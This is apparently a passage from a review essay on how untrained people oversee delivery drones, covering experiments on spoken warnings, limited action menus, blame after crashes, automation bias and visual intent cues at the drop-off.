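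In the last three minutes of each person's final session, the software announced that a sensor had failed and that its advice might be wrong. From then on, half of its recommendations were wrong. People who heard reasons now followed only 51% of the recommendations, while people who heard the short messages still followed 78%. The first group made no fewer errors than the second, because they rejected more advice without getting better at recognising which advice was bad.

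The reasons may not have caused the scepticism. The version with reasons also had a longer announcement of the sensor failure, which explained that the software might misjudge the drones' speed. That explanation alone could have made people more careful. Only about a dozen people used each version in this part of the experiment, with four incidents each.

In another experiment for the thesis, people had to speak to the assistant while playing the radar game. They worked more slowly but gave priority to the squares closest to the centre. They remembered more about the square they had just talked about and seemed to remember less about squares they hadn't yet mentioned. Bogg warns that talking about one thing may mask others. A customer who has just heard about a dog might watch the dog and miss a child coming round the side of the house. Asking "Is the grass under the drone clear?" would cover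 both the dog and the child.

### Too short or too long

A message needs enough detail that people don't have to guess, but it must also leave them time to act. The table shows this tradeoff for the customer with a smart speaker in the kitchen, who has 15 seconds before the drone reaches the ground. Speaking times are based on 150 words a minute, and the other times are invented.

| Spoken message | Listen | Find the problem | Notice, decide and act | Total |
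|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Your drone needs help." | 2 s | 10 s | 5 s | 17 s |
| "Is the grass under the drone clear?" | 3 s | 4 s | 5 s | 12 s |
| A 33-word explanation | 13 s | 3 s | 5 s | 21 s |

After the first message, the customer has to search the garden, the sky and perhaps the app to find out what is wrong. The third message might be: "The drone cannot lower your package because its camera has detected a dark object on the grass that it cannot identify. Please look outside and tell us whether the landing spot is clear." Hearing all of it leaves the customer only 2 of the 15 seconds, or none if noticing the alert took 2 seconds.

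Some customers would not listen to the whole message. If they stopped listening after 5 seconds, as the volunteers in Bogg's drone task did, they would have heard that the camera had detected something, but not what it was or what to do about it. The message works much better with the question first and the explanation after it. Customers who already know about the dog can then answer after 3 seconds, and those who are puzzled can keep listening.

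Other people may listen for too long. Colley and colleagues cite an experiment by Kutchek and Jeon in which some drivers crashed in the simulation because they waited for a warning sound to finish before taking over. Bogg's volunteers had a chance to learn that they could interrupt the voice, because they had completed a tutorial and a ten-minute practice session. A customer hearing the voice for the first time may politely wait for it to finish. The answer buttons should therefore appear with the first word, and the voice should stop as soon as the customer presses one.

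Training may also affect how much explanation people want. In Bogg's drone task, volunteers who worked in aviation split evenly between the short messages and the ones with reasons, while the others preferred the short ones 11 to 7. The numbers are small, but the difference is plausible because a remote pilot who has to justify a decision afterwards has more use for reasons than a customer who wants to get back to a phone call.

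## Online experiments in which untrained people oversee a drone

No published experiment appears to have tested how a delivery drone's announced autonomy, the timing of its messages or the effort those messages require affects how well untrained people oversee it. *Unpacking the message* (2026) and *Towards Public-Drone Interactions* (2026) come close. Both describe online studies in which people watched simulated deliveries with different visual cues, but the studies measured how uncertain viewers were about the drone's intentions, not how well they could supervise it.

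In three other online experiments, untrained people did have to follow or solve a drone's problems. All three used recordings of simulated flights. Gundappa and colleagues varied how the system explained the problem, another team varied how many actions people could choose from, and a third varied how much detail people received about several drones at once. None of the three varied what people were told about the drone's autonomy or how early the warning came.

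### Ten seconds to understand, seven to choose

Gundappa and colleagues recruited 400 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants didn't need any experience with drones, so the instructions taught them, for example, that wind is stronger higher up, that fog is thicker near the ground, and that a drone with a damaged propeller or camera flies less precisely and needs more room to land. The instructions also explained each icon on the screen, including one that showed whether the drone could land where it was.

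They then watched ten videos from the drone's camera. In one scenario, the drone flies by itself for 20 to 30 seconds towards a mountain, high up and in strong wind. In the fullest version of the take-over request, the rest goes like this:

- **0 seconds:** the computer beeps, and the icons for altitude and wind speed turn yellow.
- **About 2 seconds:** a voice says, "The drone is flying in strong wind at a very high altitude."
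- **About 5 seconds:** the voice finishes, and the video continues.
- **10 seconds:** the video ends, six buttons appear and a counter starts at seven.
- **17 seconds:** the time to choose runs out.

The drone should go down, out of the wind. Someone who has noticed only the mountain might send it up instead.

Each participant experienced one of five versions of the request, with 80 people per version. In the simplest, the computer only beeped at the start and end of the ten seconds. These people saw the same icons as everyone else, but none lit up. In the second version the relevant icons lit up, and in the third people also heard the reason in a full sentence. The other two versions changed the wording of the spoken reason or when the icons lit up.

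### Better decisions, but not in every scenario

People made the most correct decisions when they heard the reason, but the size of the advantage depends on which scenarios are counted. Gundappa and colleagues first looked at all 20, then left out seven and ran their statistical tests on the other 13. The last column is calculated from the first two, on the assumption that each scenario received the same number of answers.

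| Version | All 20 scenarios | The 13 they kept | The 7 they left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beeps only | 48.7% | 48.7% | about 49% |
| Highlighted icons | 51.3% | 56.9% | about 41% |
| Highlighted icons and a spoken sentence | 57.3% | 67.6% | about 38% |

The version with speech did significantly better than both of the others in the 13 scenarios that the researchers kept. The extra information seems to have made decisions worse in the seven they left out.

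In five of those seven scenarios, many people tried to land a damaged drone where landing was impossible. The system drew their attention to the damage but didn't highlight the icon showing that landing was impossible, because that wasn't the reason for the request. In the other two, people misunderstood the landing options or couldn't tell how much battery the drone needed to reach one.

The researchers left these scenarios out because they wanted to know whether a message draws attention to a problem, and in these cases people could notice the problem and still choose wrongly. But they decided this after seeing the answers, and removing the scenarios in which a message makes decisions worse is bound to make the message look better. A delivery company would care about the decision itself, so the results for all 20 scenarios are the better guide. Even with the best version, more than four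 in ten decisions were wrong or came too late.

The figure for beeps only is 48.74% in both sets. That may be a coincidence, or one of the figures may be a copying error. If there is an error, the advantage of speech over beeps in the 13 scenarios could be larger or smaller than 19 percentage points, but its advantage over icons alone, about 11 points, would not change.

Gundappa and colleagues made the scenarios hard on purpose, because they could not have compared the versions if nearly everyone had answered correctly. These percentages therefore do not predict how often a customer would judge a garden correctly, and the researchers warn against reading much into the size of the effect.

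People who heard the reason were also more confident than the beeps-only group that they had recognised the problem. They didn't find the solution significantly more obvious, and several participants said they would have liked a hint about what to do. The message helped with the comprehension part of situation awareness, but people still had to work out what would happen to the drone if it went up, down or sideways.

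Everyone who heard the spoken reason also saw highlighted icons, so the experiment doesn't show how well speech works by itself. Knieriemen and colleagues later described the combination as better than spoken messages alone, but no group received only speech. The effect of speech alone matters for the customer in the kitchen, who might hear a smart speaker without being able to see a screen.

### Why shorter messages saved no time

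In the fourth version, people heard the fragments "Strong wind! High altitude!" instead of a sentence. The fragments took 2.1 seconds and the sentence took 3.2. Gundappa and colleagues expected the fragments to produce faster and better decisions, but response times were about the same, and accuracy was slightly lower with fragments, though not significantly.

The experiment was unlikely to show a gain in speed, because the researchers timed responses from when the buttons appeared, which was ten seconds after the first beep in every version. People who heard the fragments finished listening a second earlier but then had to wait a second longer for the buttons. Shorter messages might save time if people could answer as soon as they were ready.

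The fragments may also have been harder to use. A listener who hears "Strong wind! High altitude!" has to work out that the two facts are connected, whereas the sentence connects them. The difference in accuracy was close to the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068), so a larger experiment might find that sentences are better.

In the fifth version, each icon lit up only when the voice mentioned it. This didn't help either. The paper's abstract reports that people responded more slowly with this version, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.063). The version may have failed to help because people had less time to look at the highlighted icons, or because the voice imposed an order that didn't match what they wanted to check first. For a delivery app, the simple choice is to show the photo of the garden at once instead of waiting for the voice to reach the word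 "grass".

People took about 3 seconds to choose in every version and said they had run out of time in only 3% of cases. Gundappa and colleagues suggest that 5 seconds would be enough instead of 7. That may be true for people who already have a hand on the mouse, but it would be a poor limit for customers who first have to put down what they are holding.

### Attentive people and unusual problems

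Participants in this experiment had no second task. They knew that each video would end with a problem, and they could watch the drone from the start. Most of the driving experiments that inspired the message design included a second task, and Gundappa and colleagues recommend adding one to their own experiment.

Without a second task, the comparison between sentences and fragments shows little about mental load. Someone who is waiting for the buttons to appear can listen to a second of speech without missing anything, but a customer on the phone may miss part of what the caller is saying.

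The problems were fairly realistic for drone pilots. Gundappa and colleagues chose them after asking ten drone users what goes wrong, and combined technical faults, bad weather and obstacles. Knieriemen and colleagues surveyed 55 people, who reported similar problems. Of the 154 situations they described, 24 involved bad weather, 19 hardware faults and 17 battery problems. But 41 of the 55 used drones in agriculture, mostly to find young deer in fields before mowing, and only 12 of the situations took place in a town or on a building site.

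Participants were doing a remote pilot's job, without a pilot's training, rather than a delivery customer's. The drone's sensors had already supplied everything they needed to know, and it was on the screen, so they contributed only their judgement. A customer would contribute local knowledge instead, and answering "Is that a dog?" takes much less knowledge of flying than choosing between going down and going left. Customers might therefore do far better than these participants on questions about their own gardens, but no better on questions about wind.

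### Taking options away

A designer can offer fewer actions if people choose badly among six. Faas, Bergs and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Give Me a Choice* with 274 people recruited through Prolific, using videos made by Gundappa and colleagues. Participants watched ten flights of a delivery drone. During each flight, they heard a beep and saw the relevant icons light up. Ten seconds later, they had up to seven seconds to choose an action.

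All participants saw six buttons. One group could use all six, but for the other three groups an AI greyed out some, leaving four, two or one. The researchers had simulated the AI and decided in advance which buttons it would grey out. In each of the first nine flights, exactly one action would save the drone, and that action was always available. In the tenth, the drone crashed whatever people did.

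Only the group with a single option saved the drone significantly more often than the others. Its members also decided faster and found the task less demanding than people with four or six options did. But they had little chance of making a mistake, because the one button they could press was always the right one.

More surprisingly, people with two options did not do significantly better overall than people with six, even though a guess is right half the time with two options and only one time in six with six. This is probably because the researchers kept the wrong options that people in the earlier experiment had picked most often. The two-option group therefore had to choose between the right action and a very tempting mistake, and the AI had removed only mistakes that few people would have made.

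A company simplifying its menu should therefore remove the options that people are likely to choose wrongly, even popular ones. For a drone over a garden, that might mean removing "Lower the package now" until someone has confirmed what is on the grass.

Faas and colleagues also found that, at the first decision, people with six options were about 15 percentage points less accurate than people with two. By the ninth, the gap had almost disappeared. Participants learned after every choice whether the drone had survived and, if it crashed, why, so the six-option group may have caught up through practice. Delivery customers get hardly any practice, so a short menu could help them more than the overall result suggests.

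The one-option group, who had only one button to press, needed about 4 seconds for the first decision and about 3 by the fifth, although they were instructed to choose as quickly as possible. The worked time budget for the customer in the kitchen allowed 3 seconds for deciding and acting, which is about what a practised participant needed but a little short for a first-time customer.

### What a single option costs

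The one-option group felt less free to make its own decisions. Participants rated this feeling, which psychologists call perceived autonomy (the participant's own, not the drone's), on a scale from 1 to 7. The group's ratings were 0.2 to 0.5 points below those of the other groups after the first flight and 0.7 to 1.0 points below after the fifth. The group also came to see the task as less meaningful, but the groups did not differ in how much fun they found it.

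Two options were enough to avoid most of this loss. People with four or six didn't feel significantly more autonomous than people with two.

Among people who had a choice, those who felt more autonomous also made better decisions. Each extra point on the scale was associated with about 5 percentage points more accuracy. Faas and colleagues suggest that feeling autonomous may improve performance, but performing well could easily have made people feel more autonomous. They learned whether they had saved the drone before they filled in the questionnaire, so those who had just prevented several crashes had good reason to agree with its statement "I can make decisions about how to prevent crashes independently."

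The researchers had workers in mind, for whom a meaningless task can become a problem over months. A recipient who answers one question about a garden doesn't need to find it fulfilling, but one who can only press "OK" may reasonably wonder why they were contacted.

The result depends on the AI never being wrong. If it had greyed out the right button, the one-option group could not have corrected it. And if software always picks the right action, asking a person first only delays it by 3 or 4 seconds. Faas and colleagues defend the one-option design as realistic because the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, which in their view include autonomous drones. A company might then need a person to approve each decision even if that person adds nothing. Asking a recipient makes sense only if the recipient has information that the software lacks.

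### Feeling responsible for a crash

The tenth flight always ended in a crash, and the researchers then asked people whom they blamed. A separate paper, *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), reports the answers. People with only one option felt less responsible for the crash than people with two, four or six. They also felt that they had done less to cause it and that they understood it less. The number of options made no significant difference among people who had more than one.

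Participants held the drone's developer about equally responsible in all four groups. The results for the AI are less clear. The paper's abstract reports no difference between the groups in how people judged it, but the analysis found a significant difference between those with one option and those with six.

Philosophers commonly hold that a person is morally responsible for a bad outcome only if they helped to cause it and understood the situation well enough. The one-option group's answers fit both conditions. They had pressed the only button available, and they felt they knew less about why the drone crashed.

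The answers of the other groups fit less well. They felt more responsible, even though nothing they could have chosen would have saved the drone. Faas and colleagues interpret this as a sign that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice, but nobody had one in the tenth flight. The extra buttons gave people the impression of a choice, which seems to have been enough to make them feel more responsible.

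The researchers call an option that can't change the outcome a pseudo-choice, and argue that a company should not use pseudo-choices to meet a legal requirement for human oversight. Their experiment suggests that if a company gave its customers several buttons, none of which would prevent an accident, some customers would still blame themselves when one happened.

Doing nothing was also a pseudo-choice. Participants could refuse every action, but they rarely did, and the drone would have crashed if they had. In a delivery, however, even a question about a single action can offer a real choice, for example if the app asks "Shall I lower the package here?" and the drone flies home when the customer answers "No".

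The company should also tell recipients who is responsible for what, since some may be uneasy about taking part in the decision. It could honestly say, "Our pilot is responsible for the flight. You are only telling us what is on the grass," as long as the pilot can still overrule the recipient's answer.

These results concern feelings about an imaginary crash, in which nobody actually lost a package or saw an animal get hurt. Participants also answered only one question about their own responsibility. After a real accident, people might judge themselves more harshly or be quicker to blame the company.

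### When several drones explain themselves

In *Explaining Autonomous Decisions in Swarms of Human-on-the-Loop Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, Agrawal and Cleland-Huang (2021) tested explanations meant to help people understand what four drones were doing on a search mission. "Human-on-the-loop" means that the drones make and carry out their own decisions while a person supervises and can step in.

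Seventy-eight paid participants without drone experience played an emergency worker who had to monitor a search by drones. Each watched one of five screen recordings of about 90 seconds, which showed a map and the drones' camera views. The recording froze after a drone explained its behaviour, and the participant then answered questions about the mission, as in the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). Seven people with drone experience, including certified pilots and developers, watched all five recordings.

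In two of the recordings, one drone reported mist that wasn't there and flew lower and slower, while another correctly detected a person on the ground and began to follow them. In the brief version, a label beside each drone on the map showed the event and the drone's reaction. In the detailed version, a larger box also showed reasons, changes in speed and height, and camera pictures.

With brief explanations, 64% of the untrained participants were aware of both events and understood what the drones had done, compared with 48% with detailed explanations. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang conclude that detailed explanations reduced awareness because people had too much to read. Many participants said that things happened too fast, and one felt they had "missed things" when they moved from the map to the video.

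But the evidence for this conclusion is weak. The 78 people were spread over five recordings, an average of about 16 per recording, so a difference of 16 percentage points may be due to just a few people. The paper reports no statistical test of the difference. The workload ratings in the table also don't suggest that the longer text overloaded people.

| What the drones reported | Questions answered correctly | Median workload |
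|---|---|---|
| A person who wasn't there | 23% | 66 |
| Real mist | 62.5% | 72.5 |
| False mist and a real person, briefly explained | 39.5% | 86 |
| False mist and a real person, explained in detail | 32% | 84.5 |
| A mechanical failure and a change of route, both real | 49% | 74 |

People found the task about equally demanding with brief and detailed explanations. Workload was lower when only one event happened, so the number of events seems to have mattered more than the length of the explanations. The boxes with detailed explanations may have drawn people's eyes to one drone while another needed attention.

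A delivery customer has only one drone to follow, so this kind of overload is less likely, but the phone call and the laptop could have a similar effect. The remedy is the same. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang recommend stating the event and the drone's reaction together in a few words and leaving out operational details. In the garden, the message would be "Object on the grass: waiting", without the drone's height or the name of its flight mode.

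In the recording with the mechanical failure, the words "Needs Manual control" and a picture of a hand-held controller blinked on the screen. Six of the seven experienced participants noticed the failure and said they would have taken over. None of them had to take control, so this shows that the alert was easy to notice, but not that they could have landed the drone.

### When the drone is wrong

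The table also shows that participants did badly when a drone made a mistake. When one drone followed an object it mistook for a person, participants answered 23% of the questions correctly, compared with 62.5% when a drone reacted correctly to mist. Five of the seven experienced participants also believed there was a person in the scene.

Agrawal and Cleland-Huang see this as automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine recommends and overlook evidence against it. Of the untrained participants who watched the drone track the object, 87.5% were aware of its action, but most didn't notice that the action was a mistake.

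This result is a problem for researchers who measure situation awareness by asking only what the drone is doing. If the drone mistakes a hose on the grass for a dog, a customer might correctly say that it is waiting because of a dog, without realizing that there is no dog. To find out whether customers understand the situation, researchers would also have to ask what is on the grass.

The researchers also conclude that explanations made automation bias worse. Their experiment can't show this, because no participant watched the same mistake without an explanation. The scenes differed too, and an object that looks like a person may be harder to judge than mist. Ten comments about the recording with that object mentioned difficulty recognising things in the video. About four in five of its viewers looked at the camera view or said they wanted to, so many of them tried to check the drone and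 failed.

The choice of participants may have added to the problem. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias, five of which used paid crowd workers on tasks they had no stake in or knowledge of. Studies of experts doing realistic versions of their own work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none. People who earn more by finishing tasks quickly have little reason to check an AI's advice carefully. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang paid their workers 2 dollars each and discarded 31 responses as vague or irrelevant.

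However, low motivation can't explain why five of the seven experienced participants made the same mistake. Both groups had to judge the scene from the drone's camera, so they couldn't independently check what the drone reported. The customer in the kitchen can, because the window gives a different view of the grass. An app makes better use of that view by asking the customer to look outside than by showing a photo labelled "dog", which invites them to agree with the label.

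### A comparison of drones and ground vehicles

A small experiment from October 2026 gives another reason not to assume that results with cars apply to drones. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), each of 18 people monitored both an autonomous ground vehicle and a drone in hazardous situations, and received information through a display, touch or both.

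People reported lower situation awareness and a higher workload when monitoring the drone than when monitoring the ground vehicle. On the SART questionnaire, they rated their understanding lower and the demands higher, but their supply of attention no lower. So they apparently paid as much attention to the drone but understood less.

Higher demands lower the SART score by themselves, so the lower ratings of understanding are more informative than the overall score. A drone's behaviour may well be harder to interpret than a car's, because drones move in three dimensions and most people have watched far more cars than drones. If so, people would need more time to understand what a drone is doing than to understand a road scene.

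Touch improved the awareness scores without raising workload, with or without the display. This fits with the pilots' wish for vibration in Knieriemen and colleagues' study, and suggests that vibration could help a customer whose eyes and ears are both busy. But the scores are only self-ratings, and vibration can convey very little. It could prompt the customer to look up, but a picture or a question would have to convey anything more.

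### Choosing an action and controlling a drone

In the two experiments with menus, participants could control the drone only by choosing among its options. Gundappa and colleagues used the menu so that people's ability to fly a drone would not affect the results. The experiments are therefore a reasonable test of whether untrained people can understand a problem and pick a response. Some participants could, and hearing the reason helped, but those who noticed the problem did not always choose well.

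How useful that is depends on what the drone does with a wrong answer. In the earlier example, a correct response saved the company 10 dollars and a wrong one cost it 20. With the best message in Gundappa and colleagues' experiment, people were right 57% of the time, wrong about 39% and gave no answer 4%. At those rates, asking for help would lose the company about 2 dollars on average (0.57 × 10 − 0.39 × 20), even if the problem were certain to be real, so it should not ask.

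If the drone refused any action that would damage it or hurt someone, and flew home instead, a wrong answer would cost no more than not asking. The same question would then be worth 5.70 dollars, minus the cost of the interruption. The 57% comes from deliberately difficult flying problems, and the dollar amounts are invented, but the comparison shows why making the options safe can matter more than improving the message.

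Choosing from a menu at the end of a video tests only a small part of controlling a drone. The participants did not have to notice the drone or interrupt another activity to attend to it. They could not stop it before the beep, so the experiments did not test whether they would have stepped in without a prompt. The picture disappeared when the buttons appeared, so they had to choose from memory. Gundappa and colleagues suggest putting the buttons on a separate screen to avoid this. In the garden, a good decision can become a bad one within ten seconds, for example if the dog gets up while the customer is reading the options.

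People also never saw the drone carry out their decision, so they had no chance to correct it. Someone who sends a real drone to the left can see it heading for the washing line and stop it. Being able to correct mistakes could make untrained people safer than you would expect from these accuracy figures, or more dangerous if they hesitate or keep changing their minds while the battery runs down.

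Taking over the flying would be harder still. *Computing on the Fly* (2026), an overview of open problems in drone computing, warns that a change in the level of autonomy can create a dangerous period in which neither the person nor the AI has full situation awareness. A menu largely avoids that problem because the software keeps flying the drone while the person decides. Participants could be wrong about the wind for several seconds without doing harm because the video had stopped. A customer who had to steer would have to understand the situation while changing it, and none of these experiments tested whether an untrained person can do that.

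## Studies of recipients and bystanders at the drop-off

In the online experiments, untrained people saw each flight on a screen, mostly through the drone's camera. Someone standing at the drop-off sees the drone from below, without icons or a map, and has to use its movements and signals to work out what it will do next.

One research group produced most of the evidence on how recipients and bystanders keep situation awareness and control at the drop-off. Shiva Nischal Lingam, of the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre and Eindhoven University of Technology, is the first author of two interview studies, a virtual reality experiment, an augmented reality experiment and three video studies. No participant encountered a real delivery drone, partly because Dutch rules require drones heavier than 500 grams to stay at least 50 metres from people.

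### What people say they want

Lingam and colleagues interviewed eleven experts in early 2023. The experts thought recipients would want to know what the drone was for, what it was doing, when it would arrive and what they themselves had to do. They often suggested lights, because people already know them from traffic, and projections on the ground to show where the drone would land. They expected daylight to wash out lights and city noise to drown out speech, so several wanted drones to give the same message in more than one way.

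The experts disagreed about whether recipients should have control, and Lingam and colleagues suggest two compromises. A recipient could have an emergency stop for when the drone comes too close, or could indicate a safe landing spot without steering the drone left or right.

The evidence on what the public wants comes from twelve people in the Netherlands. For *Human interactions with delivery drones in public spaces*, Lingam, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) interviewed each person, then split them into four groups of three to sketch drones and draw storyboards of a delivery in a park. The table summarises what the participants wanted to know.

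| Stage | Recipient | Bystander |
|---|---|---|
| Order | How the delivery works, when the drone will arrive and how to recognise it | Nothing |
| Arrival | Which drone is theirs | That a drone is nearby, what it is for and who ordered something |
| Delivery | Where the package will come down, how, and how close they may stand | Which area to avoid |
| Departure | When to clear the area | When to clear the area |

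Recognition mattered most to participants in the interviews, who listed 22 requirements for recipients about recognising the drone or the recipient, and 17 about tracking the delivery. Recognition probably matters less for a delivery to a private garden, where two drones are unlikely to arrive at once.

All twelve participants wanted recipients to get information on a phone, but only one wanted this for bystanders. Bystanders have no reason to install a delivery company's app, so the drone has to communicate with them directly.

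The researchers therefore recommend standardising the tutorial that recipients see beforehand and the signals for landing and take-off, so that anyone nearby could learn to recognise the signals whichever company owns the drone. The signal that identifies a recipient's drone should differ for each delivery. It could be a code shown on both the drone and the recipient's phone, which would avoid displaying the recipient's name in public.

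Few participants wanted to control the drone. Bystanders would find it annoying to be asked to, except in an emergency. Recipients were willing to do simple things, such as scanning a code, and one was happy to guide a drone that needed help by saying "more left, more right". Another expected a drone in trouble to speak in sentences instead of beeping.

The groups disagreed about who should make sure the landing spot is safe. Three expected the drone to find the exact spot, while the fourth had the recipient choose from suggestions on the phone. Three also expected the drone to deal with anything in the way, while one thought the recipient should clear it. This disagreement could be dangerous. A dog might go unnoticed, for example, if the recipient expects the drone to watch for it and the company expects the recipient to.

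Lingam and colleagues recommend that the drone deliver only after the recipient confirms on the phone. That would settle who is responsible, but it would also interrupt the recipient on every delivery, even though very few need help.

These twelve people were aged 25 to 34 and had never seen a delivery drone. All had a background in design, because people without one had struggled to suggest solutions in a pilot study. Their ideas are a good source of designs to test, but the counts are weak evidence of what the public wants.

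### How the drone arrives

One of the experts had suggested that drones should fly in curves, because people can predict a curved path more easily. Lingam, Petermeijer and colleagues tested this in virtual reality with 45 people (*Behavioral Effects of a Delivery Drone on Feelings of Uncertainty*, 2025). The participants stood in a simulated park while a drone brought a defibrillator for a patient on a bench.

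The drone approached at a height of 45 metres. On the straight path, it flew level until it was 7 metres away horizontally, then dropped straight down. On the curved path, it started descending 45 metres away and followed a quarter circle. Both paths ended in a hover 7 metres up and 7 metres away. After 5 seconds, the drone either landed with the package or lowered it on a cable. It then hovered for another 5 seconds before leaving.

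Throughout the flight, participants moved a slider from 0 to 100 to show how uncertain they felt about the drone's behaviour. Each person experienced all four combinations of path and delivery method three times. The straight path made people more uncertain than the curve, and landing made them more uncertain than the cable.

The table shows these effect sizes as partial eta squared, which runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variation in people's ratings that a factor explains, after setting aside the variation due to the other factors. Researchers often call 0.14 or more a large effect. A dash means the researchers reported no significant effect.

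| Measure | Straight or curved path | Landing or cable |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty during the approach | 0.53 | – |
| Uncertainty during the first hover | 0.26 | – |
| Uncertainty during the delivery | 0.15 | 0.32 |
| Uncertainty during the second hover | – | 0.28 |
| Uncertainty as the drone left | – | 0.15 |
| Trust, rated after the flight | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The path also affected people's preferences more than the delivery method did. Of the 45 participants, 91% preferred the curved path. For the delivery method, 56% preferred the cable, 31% preferred landing and the rest had no preference.

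The curved path may have reassured people because it kept the drone lower in the sky, not because it was curved. Just before its vertical descent, the drone on the straight path was 45 metres up and 7 metres away, or about 81 degrees above the horizon. People saw it as directly overhead, and one worried that the package would drop on their face. On the curved path, the drone never rose above about 65 degrees. A straight diagonal descent would have kept it even lower in the sky, but the researchers didn't test one. Either way, a drone shouldn't fly over the recipient's head.

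The researchers also asked people to draw the paths they had seen. Thirty of the 45 drew the straight path as coming closer than 7 metres, and five drew the curved path that way. This is one of the few measures in these studies that researchers can check against the drone's actual flight. The drawings suggest that an approach from overhead makes people misjudge the drone's position as well as feel nervous.

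Hovering made people uneasy too, especially after the package was on the ground. One person said, "I'm not sure what you're gonna do. Are you gonna attack me?" Having a drone hover to give the customer more time therefore has a drawback, and the drone needs to show that it is waiting and what it is waiting for.

Participants had no other task, and they knew that the drone would come from the front and deliver by itself. The drone never had a problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether a curved approach would help people notice one.

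### Asking the recipient for a gesture

The experiment closest to the customer's situation is the one that Lingam, Woziwodzki and colleagues (2025) describe in *Thumbs up or Pointing?*. Twelve people stood outdoors wearing augmented reality headsets, which added a virtual drone to their view of the real surroundings. The drone hovered 7 metres away and used lights and sounds to show that it was unsure where to land. One of three things then happened:

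- **No involvement:** the drone gave up and flew away.
- **Confirming:** the drone proposed a spot, and the participant gave a thumbs-up to accept it or a thumbs-down to make the drone try another.
- **Pointing:** the participant pointed to a safe spot and confirmed it with an "okay" gesture.

Every participant experienced all three conditions in random order. On average, they rated confirming highest for trust and usability, and no involvement lowest. Perceived safety did not differ significantly, perhaps because the drone was virtual and couldn't hurt anyone.

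In the interviews, one participant called confirming very clear and simple. People liked the flexibility of pointing, but one said it gave them "too much control" and another said they would have felt "more responsible" if the drone failed. This fits the online experiment in which people who had a choice of actions felt more responsible for a crash.

Lingam and colleagues conclude that recipients prefer a basic level of involvement, but the statistics support only part of this. Confirming and pointing both scored significantly higher than no involvement on trust and usability. The researchers report no significant difference between confirming and pointing, but with twelve participants, they could have missed a fairly large one. The evidence that recipients prefer confirming to pointing therefore comes mainly from the interviews.

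The comparison with no involvement has a different problem, because when participants had no say, they also got no package. The drone left without explanation, and they saw this as a failure of the service. The low ratings may reflect the failed delivery rather than the lack of control. A fairer comparison would include a drone that finds another spot by itself and completes the delivery, as Amazon's tries to do. If people trusted that drone as much as one that asks them for a gesture, there would be little reason to ask for one.

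The study measured how participants felt about confirming a spot, but not whether they would reject a bad one. A thumbs-up takes so little effort that someone could give it without checking the ground.

The twelve participants were 18 to 34 years old. Most were students, and nine were men. They had learned beforehand what the drone's lights and sounds meant, and the headset displayed each gesture it recognised, so they could tell that the gesture had registered. First-time customers would have neither advantage. Our customer in the kitchen would probably also have to put down the phone and go outside, where a falling package or a spinning propeller could hurt them.

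### Lights, arrows and a circle on the ground

A drone can also explain itself without asking for anything. An intent cue is a signal that shows what the drone will do next. For *DroDelivery*, Lingam, Petermeijer and colleagues (2025) worked with seven people and a professional designer to develop six visual cues:

- **Indicator lights:** two lights on the front, one above the other. The lower one blinks when the drone is coming down and the upper one when it is going up.
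- **Rotor lights:** a light under each rotor, blinking faster as the drone gets closer to the ground.
- **Direction display:** a screen with an arrow pointing up or down, as in a lift.
- **Progress display:** a screen with a bar that fills up during each stage.
- **Helipad projection:** a letter H on the ground to mark the landing spot, with a ring around it to mark the area to avoid.
- **Ripple projection:** rings on the ground that spread outwards as the drone descends and shrink as it leaves.

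Sixty people watched online videos of a delivery, one with each of the six cues and one with no cue. Half took the role of recipient and half the role of bystander. All six cues scored significantly higher than no cue for clarity, intuitiveness and social acceptability. Ratings did not differ significantly among the six cues or between recipients and bystanders.

Two larger studies then compared the indicator lights, the direction display and the helipad projection. Lingam, Petermeijer and colleagues (2026), in *Delivery from the sky*, asked 150 people in the United States to imagine they had ordered the package. For *Unpacking the message*, another 150 imagined they were walking through the park when a drone descended with someone else's order.

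The two studies had almost the same design. Each person watched eight 35-second videos. Each video showed one of the three cues or no cue, with either a landing or a cable delivery. After each video, they rated statements from 1 to 7, such as "The cues made me feel uncertain about the drone's action". The researchers explained the stages of a delivery but not what each signal meant.

Cues greatly reduced uncertainty in both studies. The table shows the averages for bystanders. The second row is calculated from the other averages in the paper.

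| Bystanders' uncertainty (1 to 7) | Cable | Landing |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 4.44 | 5.11 |
| Average of the three cues | about 2.4 | about 2.5 |

Without a cue, bystanders were more uncertain when the drone landed than when it delivered by cable. With a cue, the delivery method made almost no difference to their uncertainty. Recipients' ratings also differed very little between the two methods.

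In virtual reality, by contrast, landing had a large effect on uncertainty. A drone coming down to ground level may be more alarming in a headset than in a video on a laptop. Unlike the drone in the video, the one in virtual reality also climbed back up after landing and hovered again, which participants found confusing. The researchers would need to show people the same flight in both formats to find out which explanation is right.

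Both groups preferred the projection most, followed by the display, the lights and no cue. The lights did worse than the display on uncertainty and trust in both studies.

Lights probably did worse because of their placement. Participants had to tell which of two small lights was blinking on a drone hovering 7 metres up, and from below, the upper and lower lights looked much alike. They became easier to tell apart as the drone came down to land, but during a cable delivery it stayed up, so the lights stayed hard to read. A car's indicators are much easier to read because left and right are far apart and roughly at eye level. The result is therefore a reason to reject this arrangement of lights, but not lights in general. The researchers suggest a row of lights that moves in the direction of travel.

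The other two cues also had problems. Some people thought the downward arrow meant that the drone was landing when it was only lowering the package. The letter H had the same drawback, since it normally marks a helicopter landing site. Participants also expected that a projection would be hard to see in bright sunlight and that people or pets would block it. None of the videos tested either problem.

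The indicator lights, arrow and projection show only whether the drone is preparing to deliver, delivering or leaving, so the customer couldn't tell from them why it is waiting. If the drone can't identify a dark shape on the grass, it would need another signal, and a blinking light can't easily convey a question such as whether the shape is a dog.

Speech could let a recipient ask a drone why it was waiting and tell it that the dog was asleep. HoverAI (2026), for example, is a prototype drone that people can talk to. But a delivery drone would have to pick up the recipient's voice over the noise of its propellers, and one of the experts preferred gestures for now "because drones are loud". Lingam and colleagues left sound cues out of the larger recipient study for the same reason. A customer indoors could avoid this problem by having the same conversation through a phone or smart speaker.

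### When clearer signals bring people closer

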